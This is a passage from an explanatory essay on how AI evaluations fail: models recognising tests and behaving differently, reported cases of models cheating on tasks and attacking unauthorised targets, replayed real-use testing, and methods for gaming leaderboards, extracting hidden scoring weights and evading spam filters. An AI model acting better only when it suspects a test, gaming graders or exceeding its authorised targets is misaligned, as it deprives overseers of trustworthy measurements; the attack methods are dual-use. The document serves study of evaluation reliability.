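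Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure how often that reasoning mentions a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during part of the training of the company's o3 model. That part was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

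Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the tests, so they are better for comparing models on the same tests than for estimating p in general.

High rates of test recognition have already made some safety results hard to use. Anthropic said it withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment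 assessment of another model for a similar reason.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes tests by the research organisation Apollo Research. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

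### Suspecting a test and acting on it

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so in the formula p can be high while a is close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

A small experiment suggests this differs between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. If neither model suspected a test without the line, *a* would be about 0.8 for the newer model and 0.07 for the older one.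 If Fable 5.2 was already suspicious, its ordinary rate of cheating could be higher than 34 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about how either model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of test awareness by looking inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 per cent to correct the audit results.

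OpenAI distinguishes between metagaming, which is reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The difference matters when interpreting one of Astra's most impressive scores. In an OpenAI test that included a target the models had no permission to attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. But both models reasoned about the test unusually often. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the trap had been built. Sol's reasoning about the test evidently didn't stop it from going beyond its target, so Astra's may not explain why it stayed within its own, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

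OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from a simulation of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Suspicion that appeared in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although suspicion that didn't appear there still could.

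Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were, the test would overstate the danger. But the institute notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little reassurance.

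Some models reason about a grader whether or not there is one. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* searched for keywords in 2,544 attempts at biology tasks by the model Kimi-K3 and found references to the evaluation in about 61 per cent. On one set of tasks, the rate was 26 per cent when the prompts implied a grader and 29 per cent when LatchBio removed every mention of grading. Without those mentions, Kimi-K3 sometimes invented a grader and tried to guess its criteria.

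A model that imagined a grader everywhere would behave the same way in tests and in real use, so tests would accurately measure its ordinary behaviour. But LatchBio used only benchmark tasks, so its results can't establish whether Kimi-K3 imagines a grader when working with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's models rarely do, confirming such reasoning in only about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's responses.

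### Tests built from real use

The AI equivalent of road-testing a car is to test a model on real user requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues started with ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a model that OpenAI was preparing to release write the next reply. They counted how often the model misbehaved.

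To find out whether models could recognise replayed conversations, researchers showed GPT-5.2 its own records from real use, replays and conventional tests. They also counted how often it had mentioned grading or oversight in its reasoning.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
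| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. If it always behaved well when it could recognise a test, these tests would miss nearly all its misconduct, while replays would measure the rate of misconduct almost exactly. This is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may hardly ever think about it otherwise, as the mathematics results show.

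The replays also predicted real behaviour fairly well. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Replays were less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. They also underestimated how often it would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

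Coding agents are harder to replay because they use files and online services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues gave another model the original code and records of past responses, and had it imitate those services. A judge shown a real session beside a replay mistook the replay for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For Astra, with a newer model as the judge, the figure was 42.6 per cent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model may recognise replays that seemed real to its predecessor.

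Replays are also poor at finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Evaluators who want to know how a model behaves in an emergency usually have to make up a scenario.

Petri is a tool in which one AI model stages tests for another. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make its invented scenarios more convincing by giving it a library of real instructions, software tools and code. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, a judge mistook the test for real use in 32.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 4.6 per cent. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, perhaps because the model wasn't acting on its suspicions of being tested, or because the scenarios were still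 not realistic enough to remove them.

Real code helped much less when the scenario was strange. In one test, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The judge almost never mistook this for real use, even with real code added. Rewriting the story raised the rate of such mistakes to 15 per cent, and adding real code to the new version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations in which users had made harmful requests, so even a perfect copy of a real emergency might look like a test.

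## How many questions a secret test set can answer

A test set can become less reliable even if no developer ever sees its items, because every score reveals a little about them. A developer who keeps the changes that raised the score and drops those that lowered it will gradually fit the model to these items, including their quirks. Statisticians call this overfitting. It can happen even if the items never enter the model's training data (contamination) and the developer learns nothing about the grading criteria.

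Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the evaluator reports exact scores. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit a list of guesses, then submit it again with one answer changed. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By changing one answer at a time, they can work out the whole answer key in 1,000 submissions.

Rounding scores to the nearest whole point would make this much harder, because one answer rarely changes a rounded score. But rounding doesn't stop an attack that Blum and Hardt described in *The Ladder* (2015).

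### A high score from random guesses

The attack has three steps:

1. Answer every question by tossing a coin and submit the list. Do this k times.
2. Find the lists that scored below 50 per cent and reverse every answer on them, so that a list with a score of 48 per cent becomes one with 52.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the lists now give, and submit the result.

On 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a coin-toss list about 1.6 points above or below 50 per cent. After the reversals, the lists score 51.3 per cent on average, so each one is slightly more likely than not to be right about any given question. A single list is almost useless, but the majority view of several hundred is right much more often. With n questions, the expected score of the final submission is about

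Φ(√(2k / (πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

| Coin-toss submissions | Reported score, 1,000 questions | Reported score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 79% |

The final submission would still get only 50 per cent on new questions from the same source. Making the test ten times as long allows only ten times as many submissions before the reported score reaches the same level.

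Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which wastes half the information. On 1,000 questions it reaches about 57 per cent after 100 submissions and 71 per cent after 1,000. They prove that the attack still works if each reported score is wrong by as much as 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

The attacker doesn't need to know which questions count. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The test had 12,000 items, but only 4,000 affected the public leaderboard. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

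The coin-toss lists don't depend on any score, so the attacker could prepare them all beforehand. Only the last submission is adaptive, meaning the attacker chose it based on earlier results. One adaptive step is enough to make the reported score almost meaningless.

### Fixed questions and adaptive questions

If developers had to name all their models before seeing any scores, a test set could last much longer. For k models fixed in advance, the probability that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

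2k × e^(−2ε²n).

If an evaluator wants to be 95 per cent sure that every score is within 2 points of the truth, then by this formula 10,000 items are enough for 74 models, 20,000 for about 220,000, and 30,000 for about 660 million. Each extra 10,000 items multiplies the number of models by about 3,000, so the evaluator is unlikely to have too many models to test.

The formula doesn't cover the final submission in the coin-toss attack. The attacker can reverse any combination of the k lists, so there are 2^k possible final submissions, and the scores help the attacker pick one that fits the test set unusually well. If we replace k with 2^k in the formula, the number of items has to grow in proportion to k.

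An evaluator can do better by adding a small random error to every score, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If replacing a single test item would hardly change the probability of any score, developers can't learn much about that item from the scores, so they can't fit a model to it.

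Suppose the evaluator adds a random error of about 5 points to each score in the coin-toss attack. To reach 79 per cent, the attacker now needs about 11,000 submissions instead of 1,000 on a 1,000-question test, and about a million instead of 10,000 on a 10,000-question test. Making the test ten times longer therefore multiplies the number of submissions needed by roughly a hundred. But honest developers' scores are also typically off by 5 points, so they can't tell whether a 2-point improvement is real.

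In general, the number of adaptive questions an evaluator can safely answer this way grows roughly with n². The table expresses these results as the number of items needed for a fixed level of accuracy, ignoring smaller factors.

| Questions and answers | Items needed for k questions grow with |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact answers | log k |
| Adaptive, exact answers | k |
| Adaptive, answers with added noise | √k |

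Another method can answer almost exponentially many adaptive questions, but it is far too slow. Its running time grows with the number of different items that could exist, and if an item consists of 100 yes/no facts, that number is 2^100. Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved limits on what faster methods can do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² adaptive questions correctly. The proof assumes an opponent who already knows the true distribution of the data, which a real developer wouldn't.

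These guarantees cover the worst case, and they can be too weak to be useful for test sets of ordinary size. Rogers, Roth and colleagues, in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that they are often no better than the guarantees from simply splitting the test set into pieces and using a new piece for each question. But splitting 10,000 items among 100 questions leaves only 100 items for each answer, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

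### Giving feedback only when it matters

An evaluator can answer far more than n² questions by giving away new information only when a developer has made a mistake. Thresholdout, an algorithm that the same researchers present in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), uses two sets of items from the same source. The developer can study the training set freely but never sees the holdout set. When the developer submits a model, the evaluator follows these steps:

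1. Calculate the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, report the accuracy on the training set.
3. If they differ by more, report the accuracy on the holdout set with some random noise added, and take one unit off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

If a model gets 82 per cent on the training set and 80 on the holdout set, the evaluator reports 82, and the developer learns only that this figure is roughly right. If another model gets 90 on the training set and 79 on the holdout set, the evaluator reports a number close to 79, and the budget shrinks by one. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so developers can't learn much from which models cross it.

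The total number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, provided that fewer than about n² of them involve a model that overfits the training set. A careful developer could therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely, but one who keeps submitting overfitted models would reach the limit.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data in which no variable predicted the label. They generated 10,000 records each for the training and holdout sets, gave every record 10,000 random variables, and chose its label by chance. A simulated analyst then looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. An ordinary holdout set put the model's accuracy at over 63 per cent, when it was actually 50. Thresholdout's estimate stayed within about 4 points of the true figure. When 20 of the variables did predict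 the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good model. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it is evidence that the method can work outside the conditions the proof covers.

Most AI developers train on their own data, so a benchmark owner who wanted to use Thresholdout would probably have to publish a practice set from the same source as the secret one. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, doesn't need a second set. It takes advantage of the fact that the main purpose of a leaderboard is to show the best result so far. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old one. With a margin of 1 point, a series of submissions might go like this:

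| Submission | Score on the test set | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 72 |
| 6 | 73.4 | 73 |

The developer can't tell that the fifth submission was much better than the fourth. This makes the coin-toss attack nearly useless, because very few of the lists set a record. Even if no margin were required, only about seven out of 1,000 random lists would beat every earlier one, so the attacker would get useful feedback on only those seven.

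Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error after k submissions is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. To keep the same accuracy, the test set therefore has to grow only with log k, as it would if developers had fixed all their models in advance.

The disadvantage is that small improvements don't show up in the reported scores. Blum and Hardt suggest a version that sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs, and its rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. That competition had little overfitting, so the comparison mainly confirms that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants.

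A developer with many accounts can weaken the protection if each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt's alternative runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking and doesn't depend on who submitted what.

### Why reuse has done so little harm

Few benchmark owners use Thresholdout or the Ladder, and researchers have tested thousands of models on the same popular test sets. Researchers who checked found that this reuse had done very little damage, although in theory it could have made the test sets worthless.

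Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

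Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. If the cause had been overfitting from years of tuning, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them, but they tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while a much older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. When the researchers used only the easiest of the pictures they had collected, the models' ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

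Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses their scores on the private part only once, to choose the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

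Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 Kaggle competitions scored by simple accuracy. In the most popular of these, contestants made 35,247 submissions, and the public and private scores still matched closely. Even among the top 10 per cent of submissions in the four largest competitions, the two scores differed by no more than about 1 point. Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but one of these had not split its test set properly, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only a few people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test set should have at least about 10,000 items.

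This is good evidence that people rarely overfit a large test set by accident. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because Kaggle contestants gain little by inflating their public scores when the private ones decide who wins. A company that advertises its place on a public leaderboard has a stronger motive. Accidental overfitting also isn't always negligible. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. About 40 per cent of them showed some overtuning, meaning that the search replaced a setting with one that scored better on the validation data but worked less well on new data.

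The good results are probably due partly to the similarity of researchers' models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the pictures, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. A new model that closely resembles an earlier one is less likely to raise the best score by luck.

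The size of the test set matters more than the similarity between models. If researchers had fixed all their models in advance, ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures would have been enough to score at least 257,397 models of average accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold, or much further under an added assumption about how the models' mistakes overlap. But researchers did see earlier scores, so none of these figures is guaranteed to hold for ImageNet as people used it.

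Overfitting to a reused test set also becomes harder as the number of possible answers to each question grows, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random list of answers would get about one picture in a thousand right, and its score would reveal very little about which pictures those were. The coin-toss attack is so effective partly because a wrong answer to a yes/no question reveals the right one.

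Researchers' habits may help too. Blum and Hardt note that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Zrnic and Hardt, as summarised by Mania and colleagues, found better guarantees for people who make limited use of old results. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes model similarity and the focus on clear improvements as simple mechanisms that reduce the problem, but says they probably don't explain all of it.

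These habits protect a test set only while people follow them. Someone who wants to inflate a score can submit models that are as different as possible and study every small change in the results.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder also assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Many AI benchmarks now publish separate scores for tasks such as mathematics, translation and coding, and users value these tasks differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder can lose much of its protection under these conditions.

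Suppose a developer submits three models in turn. Model A scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in translation, model B scores 60 in both, and model C scores 10 in mathematics and 90 in translation. A leaderboard that shows only record averages reveals B's 60 but nothing about C, which averages 50. But C is by far the best choice for someone who needs only translation, so a leaderboard that also serves this user has to reveal something about C.

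Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can each, in turn, become the best by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. If it is large enough, every submission can set a record under some weighting, and the leaderboard can leak information each time.

They prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, as it does for the ordinary Ladder. But once the number of criteria reaches a certain multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 and √k by 10. Publishing only the name of the best model for each choice of weights doesn't avoid the problem.

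Since log k grows slowly, few criteria are needed to reach this point. In one of Allouah and Duchi's simulations, the attacker had 4,096 submissions, and 36 criteria were enough to reveal how lucky each random predictor had been. With that many submissions, the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large as with a single fixed set of weights.

They also ran the coin-toss attack on stored results from four real benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. For each benchmark they chose two existing models with different strengths, which took the place of yes and no, and built thousands of "routers" that sent each question to one of the two at random. They submitted these routers, kept the ones that seemed to do well, and built a final router that followed the majority.

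Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. In the single-score version, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it set a new record. In the multi-criteria version, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. They then checked the results on items that the attack had not used.

| Benchmark | Score gap, several criteria (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
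|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95% | 48% |

The score gap is the largest difference, during an attack, between the best published score and the best score on the unused items. The figures are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, so the gap was smaller in most trials. A false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the attacked items but not on the unused ones. No final router came first on the unused items in any trial.

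On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw results for about 1,018 random routers per trial when the feedback covered multiple criteria, and for about two when it was a single score. The final router in the multi-criteria attack had an average rank of 1.3 on the attacked items and 5.7 on the unused ones. LiveBench was vulnerable even with a single score, probably because the attacked part of its test set had only 204 items.

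Requiring a clear improvement before releasing feedback reduced the share of false winners, but not equally for the two kinds of feedback. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share fell to 67 per cent for multi-criteria feedback and 8 per cent for a single score. Larger margins reduced it further but could hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi's method, the Frontier Ladder, releases a model's scores, with noise added, only if the model is clearly better under some choice of weights. Its guarantee matches their theoretical limits fairly closely, but they are still looking for a simpler method that works with test sets of realistic size.

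The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, nearly all of them random. Ordinary developers don't work like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the same problem. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle don't answer this question, because those leaderboards mostly gave people one number to improve. Researchers would need to trace which comparisons influenced later models and then check whether the gains persist on new items. It is also unclear whether model similarity protects a benchmark with many criteria as well as it seems to protect one with a single score.

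Benchmark owners can reduce the risk by limiting the comparisons they offer. If users could rank models on only one criterion at a time, the test set would not have to grow with √k until the number of criteria was comparable to k, rather than log k. But a user who needs a model good at both mathematics and translation would then have no reliable way to find the best one.

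## Working out hidden criteria from repeated scores

AI developers can learn what a benchmark rewards even if its items change, just as students can learn what examiners reward even if the exam questions are new every year. Truong and colleagues distinguish between training on the test items and training only for the kinds of task the benchmark contains. Replacing the items removes only the advantage of having trained on them.

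Criteria can also be much quicker to work out than individual answers. Finding the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions one at a time took 1,000 submissions, but a grading formula may have only ten unknown weights.

### Recovering hidden weights

Suppose a booking website scores hotels by adding up ten measures, such as the quality of their photos and the speed of their replies to guests. Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and the website keeps the weights secret. A hotel's score is

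b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀,

where the x's are its measures, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If a hotel improves its photos by 10 points and its score rises from 62 to 63.5, the weight on photos is 0.15. The hotel can find all ten weights and the constant from 11 exact scores, one at the start and one after changing each measure. In general, d measures need d + 1 scores. The hotel can change several measures at once, but if two of them always move together, it will learn only their combined effect.

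The website could instead award a "recommended" badge to hotels above a secret pass mark and tell the others nothing. A hotel just below the mark can then look for the smallest improvement in photos that earns the badge, trying 50 points first, then 25 or 75, and so on. If it needs 20 extra points for photos or 40 for replies, photos have twice the weight of replies. The hotel learns only relative weights, but these are enough to choose the easiest measure to improve.

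Each answer halves the remaining range, so finding the required improvement to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) answers. A precision of 1 per cent takes about seven answers per measure, or 70 for all ten measures, and a precision of 0.1 per cent takes about ten per measure, or 100 in total. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that a search of this kind can find the weights of any such pass/fail formula to any chosen precision, if the attacker can adjust the measures freely and starts with one example that passes and one that fails.

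In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With exact probabilities, they recovered the model in 41 queries on average and 113 at most. When the model returned only yes or no, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. A third method repeatedly trained an imitation and queried the original on inputs where the imitation's predictions were least certain. After 827 yes/no answers on average, the imitation agreed with the original on over 99 per cent of inputs.

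They also copied a model that they had trained on Amazon's online service to recognise handwritten digits. Copying it took 650 queries and cost seven cents.

A neural network is harder to copy because it passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported recovering a network with about 935,000 parameters from only its final answers, such as "dog" or "car". However, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that one step of those experiments relied on looking inside the network.

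Ito and colleagues copied networks without that help, and their copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of random inputs. But the networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that neurons that almost never switch off can make the difficulty of recovery grow exponentially with a network's depth. An evaluator who wants to hide exact criteria would therefore do better to use a large network than a weighted sum.

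### Passing without knowing the formula

A measured party often doesn't need to know the exact criteria. Lowd and Meek showed this with spam filters, which decide whether to block an email partly by checking which words it contains. A word is either present or absent, so a spammer can't adjust it gradually the way a hotel can adjust its photos. Lowd and Meek proved that in this case even finding out whether a particular word matters can be computationally intractable.

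But a spammer only wants to get a message through with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate email that the filter accepts and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. It then does two things:

1. Undo the alterations one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the message.
2. Try to replace two of the remaining alterations with a single new one, and repeat both steps until nothing more works.

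The result never needs more than twice as many alterations as the best possible disguise.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the simulated spammer could add or remove 1,000 common English words, the median attack used about 10,000 test emails against one filter and 25,000 against the other. The median disguise changed 12 words for the first filter and 34 for the second. Across all the word lists they tried, over half of the disguises were within 17 per cent of the smallest possible number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50 per cent. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of attacks on one filter and 28 per cent on the other that couldn't start because changing words in the body of the email didn't affect the filter's decision.

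*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a broader family of classifiers. An evaluator may therefore keep most of a formula secret and still fail to prevent gaming.

### What rounding, noise and delay achieve

Rounding gives little protection if the measured party can make large changes. If the booking website rounds scores to whole points, a 10-point improvement in photos might raise the score by one or two points, which suggests a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. A 50-point improvement would raise it by seven or eight, which narrows the estimate to between 0.14 and 0.16. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only yes/no answers.

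Random errors protect the weights better. Suppose the website adds a fresh error with a standard deviation of s points to every score. The hotel tries N different profiles and sets each measure c points higher in half of them than in the other half, varying the measures independently. Its estimate of each weight will typically be wrong by

2s / (c√N).

With errors of 5 points and changes of 50, the hotel needs 400 scores to estimate the weights to within about 0.01. Halving the error in the weights would take 1,600 scores. But honest hotels also receive scores that are typically wrong by 5 points.

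Noise designed to protect test items may do nothing to hide the criteria. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. The program reveals nothing about the data, but anyone can work out the weights.

A delay doesn't reduce the number of results a hotel needs, but it makes them take longer to collect.

| What the website returns | Results needed for ten weights | Time at one result a month |
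|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 11 | 11 months |
| Badge or no badge | 70 | Almost 6 years |
| Scores with random errors of 5 points | 400 | 33 years |

The limit of one result a month matters more than the wait for each result. A hotel can plan all 11 profiles for the exact-score method in advance, so it would wait only once if it could submit them together. The search for the badge takes at least seven rounds because each trial depends on the previous answer. Eleven hotels that shared their results could get the exact weights in a single month, but publishing only new records, as the Ladder does, would slow them down.

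All these methods delay the discovery of hidden criteria, which is useful only if the evaluator changes the criteria first. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat a spam filter would still help after the filter is retrained.

### A benchmark that developers gradually learn

Truong and colleagues model a developer who learns what a benchmark tests and an evaluator who keeps correcting it. They first prove that no fixed, published benchmark can guarantee the best model for society if it omits tasks that might matter, because a different model could be far better at one of the omitted tasks.

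This is a worst-case result. If training for the published tasks also improves the unlisted ones, the loss may be small.

Drawing tasks at random from a hidden list can do better, but the benefit fades as the developer sees more draws. In the repeated version of the model, the evaluator scores a new AI model on k tasks each round and then reveals which tasks they were. After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks. If |F| is the number of tasks that matter to society, the developer's belief about the next test is

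kt / (kt + |F|) × (frequencies in past tests) + |F| / (kt + |F|) × (original belief).

The proof assumes that the original belief matches what society needs. As the weight on past tests grows, the developer trains more for the evaluator's habits and less for society's needs. Truong and colleagues call the resulting loss misalignment. It is at most 4B × kt/(kt + |F|), where B is again the largest possible gap between two models on any one task.

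If 400 tasks matter and each round reveals eight, the weight on past tests is 2 per cent after one round, 17 per cent after ten and 50 per cent after fifty. It eventually approaches 100 per cent.

The evaluator can slow this down by correcting the benchmark. In each round it discovers a neglected task, perhaps through users' complaints, and moves a fraction ρ of the benchmark's weight to that task and similar ones. Larger gaps are more likely to come to light. The corrections bring the benchmark closer to what society needs, and they also make the developer's old observations out of date. The developer never has more than about k/ρ useful observations, so the weight on past tests levels off at

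k / (k + ρ|F|).

If ρ is 0.1, this is 8/(8 + 40), or 17 per cent.

Truong and colleagues estimate that the main limit on misalignment changes after about |F|/(k + ρ|F|) rounds, which is roughly eight in this example. Before then, misalignment is limited because the developer hasn't seen enough tests to exploit the benchmark. Afterwards, the limit depends on how well the evaluator has corrected the benchmark. This estimate is rough because corrections are imprecise. In one of their worked examples with ρ = 0.1, the guarantee from corrections never falls below about 0.4, so with eight tasks per round, the 17 per cent limit on what the developer can learn would always be the stronger guarantee.

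### Precise scores or a longer-lasting secret

An evaluator could slow the leak by revealing fewer tasks, but a score based on fewer tasks is less reliable. If a model's results on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in a score based on k tasks is about σ/√k. The table uses a σ of 30 points and 400 tasks.

| Tasks revealed per round | Typical error in score (points) | Weight on past tests after 50 rounds, no corrections | Long-run weight if ρ = 0.1 |
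|---|---|---|---|
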